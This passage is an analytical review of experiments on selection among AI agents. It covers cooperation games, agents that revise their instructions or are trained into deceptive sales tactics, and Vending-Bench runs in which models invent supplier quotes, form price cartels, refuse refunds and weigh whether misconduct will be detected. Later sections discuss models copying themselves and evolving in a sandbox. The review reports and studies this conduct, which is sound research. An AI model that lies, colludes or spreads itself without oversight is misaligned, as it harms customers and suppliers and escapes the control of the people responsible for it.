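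No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. But the donor sees how much the recipient gave in the previous round, and how much the recipient's partner in that round had given before that. Agents can therefore earn a reputation for generosity, and donors can refuse to help those that gave little. After each game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times with each of three models.

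Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o, and changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One first-generation Claude agent planned to give away 40% of its wealth in the first round, while a tenth-generation agent planned to give 62% and to cut its donations to anyone who gave too little. The corresponding GPT-4o agents planned to give 20% in the first generation and 6% in the tenth.

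Cooperation took off in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its wealth on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that if initial giving is below some threshold, agents end up refusing to give to each other. If they are right, small chance differences at the start can determine whether a population becomes cooperative, and five runs are too few to estimate how often that happens.

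The effect of adding punishment also depended on the model. In a second version of the game, a donor could spend some of its wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude groups became richer and used punishment in only 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini groups became poorer and used it in 14%.

The experiment had no neutral control, so selection may not have caused these trends. Vallinder and Hughes examined the best run for each model. In six generations of the Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, but the effect looked weak. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude's groups might therefore have become more cooperative even if survivors had been chosen at random, which would be simple to test.

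The agents also knew the rules and that the best performers would survive, so they could work out a good strategy by reasoning. The donor game therefore combines selection with planning, as a real market of AI agents probably would. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately ruled out such reasoning in their own study.

### Newer models in the prisoner's dilemma

The closest test of newer models uses a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a game of 1,000 rounds and turn them into computer programs.

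The programs then competed in populations of 12, with four agents of each attitude. At each step, one agent was copied, with more successful agents more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced another agent, until all 12 had the same attitude. Offspring inherited their parent's attitude exactly, so biased rewriting could not affect the outcome. Without selection, each attitude would take over in a third of the runs, which provides a neutral benchmark.

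Aggression did worse than this benchmark in all 12 combinations of model and prompting method, taking over in 2% to 27% of runs. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten combinations and the neutral one in two. Most of the cooperative strategies stopped cooperating with an opponent that kept defecting, so aggressors missed out on the rewards of mutual cooperation. In one case, aggressive agents based on GPT-5.4 Mini earned 45% as much as cooperative ones.

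Mistakes weakened this defence. When 10% of moves were the opposite of what the agent had chosen, aggression became more successful in every combination, and in three of them it took over in more than a third of runs. Asking a model to criticise and improve its strategies could also make aggression more successful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised aggression's share of victories from 2% to 23%, because the aggressive strategies improved more than the cooperative ones.

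GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the donor game. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that a difference between model generations may explain this. But GPT-4o had also favoured cooperation in an earlier version of the prisoner's dilemma experiment, so the choice of game may explain much of the apparent reversal.

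In that study each model translated its own strategies into code, so aggressive strategies could do badly because the model programmed them poorly. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate the strategies of four Chinese models. With the standard prompt, aggression won 1% of runs with Qwen3-Max and 9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5% for both the Chinese models and the Western models of the first study. The choice of model therefore mattered more than its country of origin, although aggression won well under a third of runs throughout.

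### Larger groups and anonymous players

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied games in which agents can't tell who cheated them, so they can't retaliate against that player specifically. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of three models and given a "collective" or "selfish" instruction. The assistants played in groups of 4 or 64 and learned only how many members had cooperated in the previous round.

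In the first of the three games, each player keeps one unit or puts it into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among everyone. In a group of $n$ players, a contributor gets back $2/n$ of its own unit, which is 50% in a group of 4 and about 3% in a group of 64. In the second game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the third, the players harvest a shared resource that recovers only if they limit how much they take.

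After each set of games, every user compared earnings with a randomly chosen user and might copy that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same and rose to at most 73% if the other had earned far more, so success gave only a moderate advantage. Users also occasionally switched model or instruction at random. Willis and colleagues ran this process for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size.

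| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total earnings to 100% for the best. If copying did not depend on earnings, about half of the users would end up with each instruction. Compared with that baseline, selection favoured selfishness in five of the six cases and slightly favoured the collective instruction when groups of four shared a resource.

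Small groups help cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain no selfish members. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four is entirely collective, and its members do well enough for others to copy them. A random group of 64 is practically never entirely collective, so selfish members can exploit the others in almost every group.

The most successful selfish assistants in the large groups were based on GPT-5.4 Mini, the most cooperative model in the prisoner's dilemma. They made up 65% of all users in the common-fund game and 80% in the threshold game. The two experiments used different instructions and different rules for copying, so the contrast has more than one possible cause. Still, a model's results in a two-player game are a poor guide to what will spread in a large group of anonymous agents.

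### A simulated society in which selfish agents died out

Cooperation did better in a richer setting. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-mini agents to simulate a small society of hunter-gatherers. Agents could gather plants, hunt together, talk, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their parent's moral type exactly. Each run began with two agents from each of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents cared about their family, reciprocal agents helped those who shared their concern for others, and universal agents helped everyone.

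| Setting | Runs | Universal survived | Reciprocal survived | Kin-focused survived | Selfish survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At least one selfish agent survived to the end in only 4 of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for universal agents. When food was scarce, some selfish agents attacked each other because they saw each other as dangerous rivals. Universal agents did best when agents couldn't see each other's types. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and refused to help, whereas universal agents helped everyone and quickly earned a good reputation.

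The counts overstate the evidence for cooperation. Children started with very little health and usually needed food from their parents, but Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as giving their children no care. They had a reason, since a selfish agent that cared for its children would be hard to tell from a kin-focused one, but the definition put selfish lineages at a disadvantage from the start. With only two founders per type and no neutral control, chance would also have eliminated some types in many runs.

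The result does fit the other experiments in that cooperative agents did well where they could choose their partners or refuse to help cheats, and badly in large anonymous groups where they could do neither.

### Agents that learn to win by deceiving

The best-known results on deception come from experiments in which a single agent or model changes, with no selection among a population. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only the bidders' statements and chose a winner. GPT-4o also served as an auditor, comparing those statements with the private descriptions.

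After one session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. In the version that did not mention deception, the six models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before this revision and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of an agent's turns that contained a deceptive statement rose by 12 to 20 percentage points (from 64% to 78% for GPT-5, for example).

Before any revision, the agents already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. The revision made them deceive more often and win much more often, but the experiment does not show how much of their success came from the extra deception and how much from better salesmanship.

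Ying and colleagues also told some agents to aim for honesty when they revised their instructions, and others to aim for deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract when guided toward honesty. But the auditor still found deception in about 40% of honesty-guided agents' turns, and the number of deceptive claims per session rose above 5 for Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance.

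The researchers then tried the revised instructions in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen agents guided towards deception won the contract in all nine, while Qwen agents guided towards honesty won 67%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception carries over to new situations better than honesty does. However, the gap for Qwen is only three contracts, and the honesty-guided agents still won far more often than agents with unrevised instructions, which won 11% to 22%.

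They also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. Testing that would require putting a few honest agents into a population of deceivers and seeing whether honesty spreads. This experiment had no such population, and each agent revised its instructions only once.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models' weights instead of their instructions. They had two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winners. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou did the same with election messages and social media posts.

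The paper's headline result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures describe the Llama model, but they come from different training methods. With the first method, its pitches won 56.3% of contests against the untrained model's, 6.3 percentage points above an even split, and misleading pitches became 5.7% more common. With the second, the gain was 5.9 points and misleading pitches became 14.0% more common, rising from 2.28% to 2.60% of all pitches, or about three more in every thousand.

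Unwanted behaviour increased in 18 of El and Zou's 20 comparisons across the three tasks, even though the models were told to stay truthful. More of this behaviour did not always bring more success. With the first method, Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate barely changed. In social media posts, Qwen's rate of false information nearly tripled with the second method, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Both models became more popular with the simulated audience.

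Like OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, such changes belong in the transmission term and can push in the same direction as selection. An unwanted trait would then spread faster than it would through selection alone.

### Test scores as fitness

Developers also choose which models to keep by testing them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this kind of selection in a mathematical simulation without language models. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value, which is positive if it does good in the world, and a signal, which is positive if it raises the model's test score. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but raises the score. Models with higher scores have more descendants.

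The outcome depends mainly on $\rho$, the correlation between signal and true value. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This share is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value ($\rho = 0$), about 10% if $\rho = 0.8$, and zero if the test is perfect. After selection with the unrelated test, the average share was 34.7%. Such a test removes low-scoring beliefs whether or not they are harmful, and half of the high-scoring beliefs that remain are harmful.

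In a more complex version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, one good, one roughly neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that selection tripled the share of deceptive beliefs. The average belief in the neutral cluster had a true value only slightly above zero, so that cluster could also contain many beliefs that did harm but raised the score. Some of the 32% was therefore probably present before selection began.

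Eicher also tried several remedies. Evaluators who gradually became better at recognising true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but average test scores fell. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered the population's true value. When Eicher combined both measures with random changes in the models' beliefs, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, true value rose and test scores held steady. The random changes introduced new beliefs, and the better tests were more likely to favour the good ones.

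Boudry and Friederich doubted that deception could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. In Eicher's simulation, developers do respond, but this works only if their tests get better at measuring what matters. How well real safety tests do this is unknown, so the simulation can't show which outcome is more likely.

### Claims 1, 3 and 4

For claim 1, Pilgrim and colleagues show that a system prompt is enough for inheritance. On average, fewer than 50 replacements per run completely changed a population's behaviour without changing the model's weights. But the researchers built the copying into the experiment. Companies do copy and adapt one another's prompts, but no one has measured how often, or whether they prefer the prompts of the most profitable agents.

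Claim 3 holds in some of these populations and fails in others. Wrong answers spread where the rules charged agents only for tokens, and selfishness spread in large anonymous groups. Accuracy spread where the rules penalized errors, and aggressive strategies mostly lost where agents could retaliate. What spread depended on the payment rule and the underlying model, so these experiments show no sign of a general tendency for selection to make AI agents worse. None of the experiments with language models put honesty itself under selection in a population. An obvious next step would be to combine the bidding contests of Ying and colleagues with the bankruptcies and neutral control of Pilgrim and colleagues.

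There is less evidence on claim 4, because no experiment with language models included a developer who corrected each generation. The closest case is the possible bias in Claude's rewriting, which may have pushed accuracy up while the charge for tokens pushed it down. Selection easily outweighed any such bias, but the bias was accidental and may not have existed. A developer who wanted accurate agents could add to every new prompt an instruction to show all working. Repeating the experiment with that correction, and varying how many new prompts receive it, would show how much correction is needed to keep accuracy from falling.

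## How agents behave in simulated markets

If dishonest agents earn more than honest ones, and companies keep and copy the agents that earn most, dishonesty will spread. Studying the copying requires a population, such as the one in the arithmetic market. Researchers can study the link between conduct and earnings without any copying, by putting different models in charge of the same business and comparing each model's earnings with its behavior. In terms of the Price equation, they look for a covariance between a trait and fitness, with profit standing in for fitness.

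### A vending machine for a year

The longest series of such tests comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for one simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swindle it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A model that fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

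In the Arena version, several models run rival machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each is scored on its own balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents know their rivals are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

Solo and Arena balances are not comparable, because competition in Arena pushes prices down. Press reports have mixed them up. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents Opus 5's record average of $11,182 as the result of competition, but Opus 5 earned it in solo runs, with no other agents to collude with.

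### Claude models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in solo runs in February 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500, as Futurism reported. Opus 4.6 got some of its low prices by lying. It told one supplier that other distributors were quoting $0.50 to $0.80 for a bag of chips, but Andon Labs found that it had invented these quotes, Inc. reports. It falsely told another supplier that it bought from nobody else and got a 40% price cut, according to the fan site Claude World. In the Arena, it recruited all three rivals into a cartel to keep prices high.

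Opus 4.6 also avoided paying refunds, and in its review of the year it credited this with saving hundreds of dollars. Even $500 would be about 6% of its final balance. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$1,367 on that balance, so the gain from refusing refunds would be hard to detect in the scores.

Opus 4.7 also invented quotes and paid no refunds, but it earned less in the Arena than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which quoted real prices and refunded every customer. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in some price cartels.

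Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned much less than Opus 4.7. It still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and Andon Labs found none of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. The way it lost money suggests that honesty was not the cause of its lower earnings. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also often left its machine mostly empty and refused to lower its prices when sales stopped. It did much better when Andon Labs limited its reasoning, probably because it then ran out of working memory less often.

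Honesty might explain only one of Opus 4.8's weaknesses, its negotiating. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and it invented quotes when it negotiated. Nobody has measured how much of the price difference the invented quotes account for.

Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported deception again. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a competing offer that did not exist, and planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 finished behind both and was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Only Opus 4.8 ever accepted these proposals.

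In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

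### Cartels and broken truces

In July 2026, Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its price to $2.14 when the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026).

A seller can increase its profit by undercutting the agreed price of $2.15. At that price, each bottle earns $0.65, so three sellers who split the customers equally each earn about $0.22 for every bottle sold at the location. A seller who charges $2.14 earns $0.64 on each of its own sales, and Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. That seller would earn more than under the agreement if its share of sales rose from 33.3% to just 33.9%, and nearly three times as much if it captured every sale. This is a prisoner's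 dilemma, and the gain lasts only until the rivals respond.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals. It also ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

Cartels hurt customers, but they do not necessarily give the agents that start them an advantage. Selection depends on relative success, so an agreement that raises every member's profit by the same proportion causes no selection among them. An agent that proposes a cartel would gain an advantage only over agents outside it, such as those running machines in other places. An agent that joins and then undercuts the agreed price gains an advantage over its partners.

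Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that no cartels formed in the next contest, four Arena games played in September by new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The average across the three was about $8,850, compared with about $5,870 in July. The September models may simply have been better at business, but they clearly did well without fixing prices.

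However, all three deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. This saved 26% per can and is the most direct evidence in these tests that lying can save money, though the run doesn't show whether the second supplier would have agreed to the same price if asked honestly.

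### Does misconduct pay?

Nine models have both a published solo balance and a description of how they treated suppliers. The balances are averages of five or six runs.

| Model | Solo balance | Seen lying to suppliers? | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | No lies of any kind found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
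| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | Hid duplicate shipments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No | Undercut a price floor it had proposed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No | Paid refunds, joined some cartels |

The three models not seen lying to suppliers rank first, sixth and ninth. They averaged $10,886, and the six that lied averaged $10,723, a small difference relative to the spread of the scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from about $4,600 in favour of lying to about $5,000 in favour of honesty, so the data can't rule out a large effect in either direction. Adding Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would not settle the question, because one was honest with suppliers, the other was not, and neither made the top ten of the September leaderboard.

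Even that interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the nine models were independent. All three honest models come from OpenAI and four of the six others from Anthropic, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing two companies. The models also came out at different times, and the best score on the benchmark has risen by about $822 a month. A model released three months after another could therefore be expected to earn about $2,500 more, regardless of whether it was honest.

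Comparing successive models from one company does not help much either. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra earned even more and never lied. Opus 5.5 did not collude, unlike Opus 5, and it earned less in solo runs. Collusion can't explain that difference, because solo runs have no rivals to collude with.

With scores this scattered, detecting a $1,000 advantage for lying would take more than 110 models of each kind. Running one model many times with two sets of instructions, one of which forbids false statements, would be much cheaper. Comparing the balances would then measure how much money honesty costs a model of a given ability. Knowing how often each model lies would also help, since Andon Labs mostly reports which kinds of misconduct it found, with examples.

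Misconduct could still spread even if it doesn't raise profits. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees to OpenAI, against $810 with Astra. After those fees, Astra is ahead by only about $380. An operator with little money for fees, or one using the same model for work where Astra's advantage was smaller, would reasonably choose GPT-6 Sol and get its habit of lying to suppliers as well. Lying would then spread as a correlated trait, because operators were selecting for low fees. An operator might never find out, because the lies are buried in thousands of messages and don't show up in the bank balance.

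### Other simulated markets

Agent Bazaar, a simulation published in May 2026, had five firms compete over 365 simulated days and recorded how often they went bankrupt. Agents the researchers trained behaved better than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and also outperformed them. Agents can therefore be both well behaved and successful when a developer trains for both. But the result does not show that good conduct caused the success, because the training may also have made the agents better at that particular market.

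A study from September 2026 used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when they agree. Researchers set what each item is worth to each buyer and what it costs each seller, so they can calculate the price at which supply equals demand. Experiments since the 1960s have shown that human traders usually get close to that price within a few rounds. In the 2026 study, markets of language models converged less well than human ones. This matters for selection because when prices are off, some traders profit from others' mistakes. Their earnings then depend partly on whom they happened to trade with, which makes earnings a noisier guide to their own traits.

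### Would agents behave this way in a real business?

The agents often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was part of the simulation. A model that believes it is harming no one may do things it would not do to real people. Andon Labs' co-founder still concludes that even the best models cannot be trusted to run real businesses without supervision, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*.

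Fable 5's awareness of the simulation cannot fully explain its behavior. The model lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had cared only about whether the victims were real, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids only misconduct that is easy to detect. It is equally possible that safety training covers fraud more thoroughly than sharp negotiation. The difference matters because a model that avoids only detectable misconduct would behave worst where nobody is checking.

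Opus 4.8's behavior gives some support to the first explanation. When it turned down a chance to collude, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of punishment, and before joining one cartel it considered whether anyone would report it. The stated reason for similar refusals by an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

The system prompt also pushes the agents towards profit by telling them that they will be judged solely on their bank balance and should do whatever it takes. Few employers would give such blunt instructions. But every model gets the same pressure to make money, and GPT-6 Astra made the most without lying, so the prompt can't explain the differences between models. It may well raise the overall level of misconduct, but milder instructions would probably not remove it entirely, judging by El and Zou's sales-pitch experiment.

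The most serious objection is that real markets punish some of this behaviour. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, customers who are refused a refund can dispute the charge with their bank, and people stop using a machine that cheats them. The simulation also ends after a year, so a good reputation is worth nothing on the last day. Simulated profits from cartels and refused refunds are therefore probably too high. The objection is weaker for lies to suppliers, because a real wholesaler can seldom check what a competitor charges, and buyers have long bluffed about it. Researchers have already simulated a town economy with 100 agents over 26 weeks, so a test with lasting reputations and repeat customers should be feasible.

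Real businesses run by AI agents have so far provided more evidence about the agents' competence than about their honesty. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office to see how the simulated results would carry over. Staff talked Claude into discounts, and the shop lost money. By August, AI agents were running seven real vending machines, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). These were in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, whose staff are not typical customers.

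The newest models did no better with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete for profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. One that sold same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales but spent only $65 per business on advertising.

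Selecting the most profitable agent after those 77 hours would have favored doing very little. The test also provides almost no evidence about whether dishonesty is profitable, because the rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages, and reputations had no time to form.

### Claims 2 and 3

These markets support part of claim 2, that differences in spread depend on traits. Every Vending-Bench model starts with the same money and the same task, so distribution and brand can't affect its score. GPT-6 Astra still earned almost twice as much as Opus 4.6, a gap several times larger than the published margins. Ordinary business skills, such as finding cheap suppliers and keeping the machine full, were the traits that clearly mattered. The simulations don't show whether companies choose models based on such earnings, and the usage records suggest that the price of the model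 matters too.

The evidence is weak both for and against claim 3, that unwanted traits are among those that spread. Some lies got individual suppliers to lower their prices, and breaking a price agreement can be profitable while rivals are slow to react. But models that lied did not earn more than those that didn't, and the highest earner was honest. These results give developers no obvious commercial reason to tolerate lying and little commercial reason to remove it.

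## Copying and redesign without human control

In the experiments on agent populations, researchers set the rules for which agents to copy. Claim 5, that people are losing control over which systems multiply, is about AI systems that multiply without anyone deciding that they should. Such a system might copy its own weight file, produce offspring that differ from it and pass those differences on, or design a quite different program as its successor. These abilities affect selection differently, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

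### Exact copies

Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, point to tests in which AI systems have already copied themselves, sometimes without explicit instructions. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but warn that it could move AI from a breeder setting to an ecosystem setting.

However, a copied weight file is identical to the original, so exact copying produces no new variants for selection to act on. In the Price equation, the transmission term is zero and the selection term lasts only as long as the existing variants differ. The three invented assistants in the first section had flattery scores of 2, 4 and 6. If they could only copy themselves exactly, average flattery could rise to 6 as assistant C took over, and would then stay there. A self-copying model could become very numerous and might do great damage by taking over other people's computers, but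 it would not adapt, because every copy would be the same model its developer trained.

This argument covers only the weights, but an agent may also have a system prompt, memories and tools that could differ between copies. In the simulated arithmetic markets, every agent ran on the same Claude model, and selection transformed the population through the prompts alone. Copies of one weight file could in principle evolve the same way if each passed its notes and instructions to the next, though Müller and colleagues cite no case of this.

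### Small models that evolve

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Hintze reported experiments in which models reproduced with heritable variation. The experiments ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and most used tiny models with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters. Each model carried a text that Hintze calls its genome. To reproduce, a parent wrote out this text and a new model learned it. Any copying errors were mutations. Most mutations were fatal to the offspring, but one harmless mutation passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, which showed that mutations could be inherited.

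Hintze then let 100 models compete for 16 generations. Each had the same amount of computation, so models that copied themselves accurately and with little computation left more working offspring. The founding model was a deliberately poor copier, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. By the end, the average was 92%. Two mutations caused most of the improvement. In a direct count, the founder produced 2 exact copies among 24 offspring, a descendant with one of the mutations produced 12 among 21, and a descendant with both produced 21 among 25. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations. Hintze reports only one such population and no neutral control, but chance is unlikely to explain such large jumps in the trait that selection favoured.

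In an earlier population, the fastest replicators became parents most often. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out one generation later.

Hintze also followed single lineages for longer. One carried instructions for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Under selection for game score, it went from random to perfect play in 107 generations, which took 75 minutes on one chip. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its reproduction. After 300 generations, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

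Like those facts, good behaviour that did not help a lineage reproduce could disappear without any selection against it, although the loss in this experiment was slow.

### Why selection can switch off mutation

Because most mutations do harm, selection usually favours accurate copying. In living things, chance and the extra time and energy that accurate copying takes stop the mutation rate from falling to zero. Language models have no such limit, and the mutation rate in some of Hintze's populations fell to zero.

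In Hintze's experiment, models passed their weights directly to their offspring, with random changes, instead of training each offspring from a text. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Average scores in the block game rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve others survived but stopped changing, because nearly all their working members had a defect that disabled mutation. The defect spread because models that had it produced no broken offspring.

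Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, and all 80 populations in that trial died out. Lineages of this kind may therefore limit their own evolution, though they could still spread, since a population can grow without changing. The result also depends on the design, because the lineage that mastered the block game varied only its playing instructions and left most of its copying machinery unchanged.

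### The cost of teaching a large model's successor

A large model can't write out everything it knows in one text, but it can generate a great deal of text and train a new model on it, which Hintze calls teaching. The parent in this experiment was Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model with 600 million parameters. After training on two billion tokens, which took about two days on a data-centre chip, the child could reproduce the genome text almost perfectly. But on standard tests it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. The best-fitting curve suggests that more training would never raise this share above about 41%, but a straight line fits the data equally well and implies no ceiling.

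Hintze estimates that 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. With 100 cards, the same generation would take 16 days, so buying more cards could overcome this obstacle. But Qwen3-0.6B is too small to write the program that reproduction requires, and Hintze had to train it to produce one. The smallest model that wrote a working program had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. If training text has to grow in proportion to model size, teaching a child of that size would take about 2,000 times as much computation (45 × 45). Even a child as weak as the one in the experiment would then take some 11 years on the data-centre chip.

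A large company has thousands of such chips, but a model running unnoticed on someone else's computer probably does not. Hintze concludes that replication by teaching is infeasible for large models for now, and that current models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect. Both conclusions could change as hardware and training methods improve.

Hintze did not test a method that needs less compute, in which a model copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on a text that it inherits and varies. Copying weights takes little compute, and varying the text would make the copies differ. This is the most plausible way for large models to evolve. People already commonly make derivatives on Hugging Face in much the same way, but they choose the parent models and the data.

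### A one-way tree of successors

An AI system that designs its successor doesn't have to copy itself. Harris models this as a tree that starts from a single program. Each program suggests possible successors, each with some probability, and those successors suggest others. Branches never rejoin and no program appears twice, because Harris assumes that redesign changes a program too much for its line to return to an earlier form. In DNA, by contrast, a later mutation can undo an earlier one.

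Each program suggests its own successors, and people decide how much computing power to give them. That amount is the program's fitness. People might base it on how well the program does useful work or on their own impression of the program.

A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the size of program $n$'s line after $s$ generations, starting from one unit, and let $\langle f(t)\rangle_n$ be the average fitness in that line $t$ generations after it began. Then

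$$Z_n(s)=\langle f(0)\rangle_n \times \langle f(1)\rangle_n \times \cdots \times \langle f(s-1)\rangle_n$$

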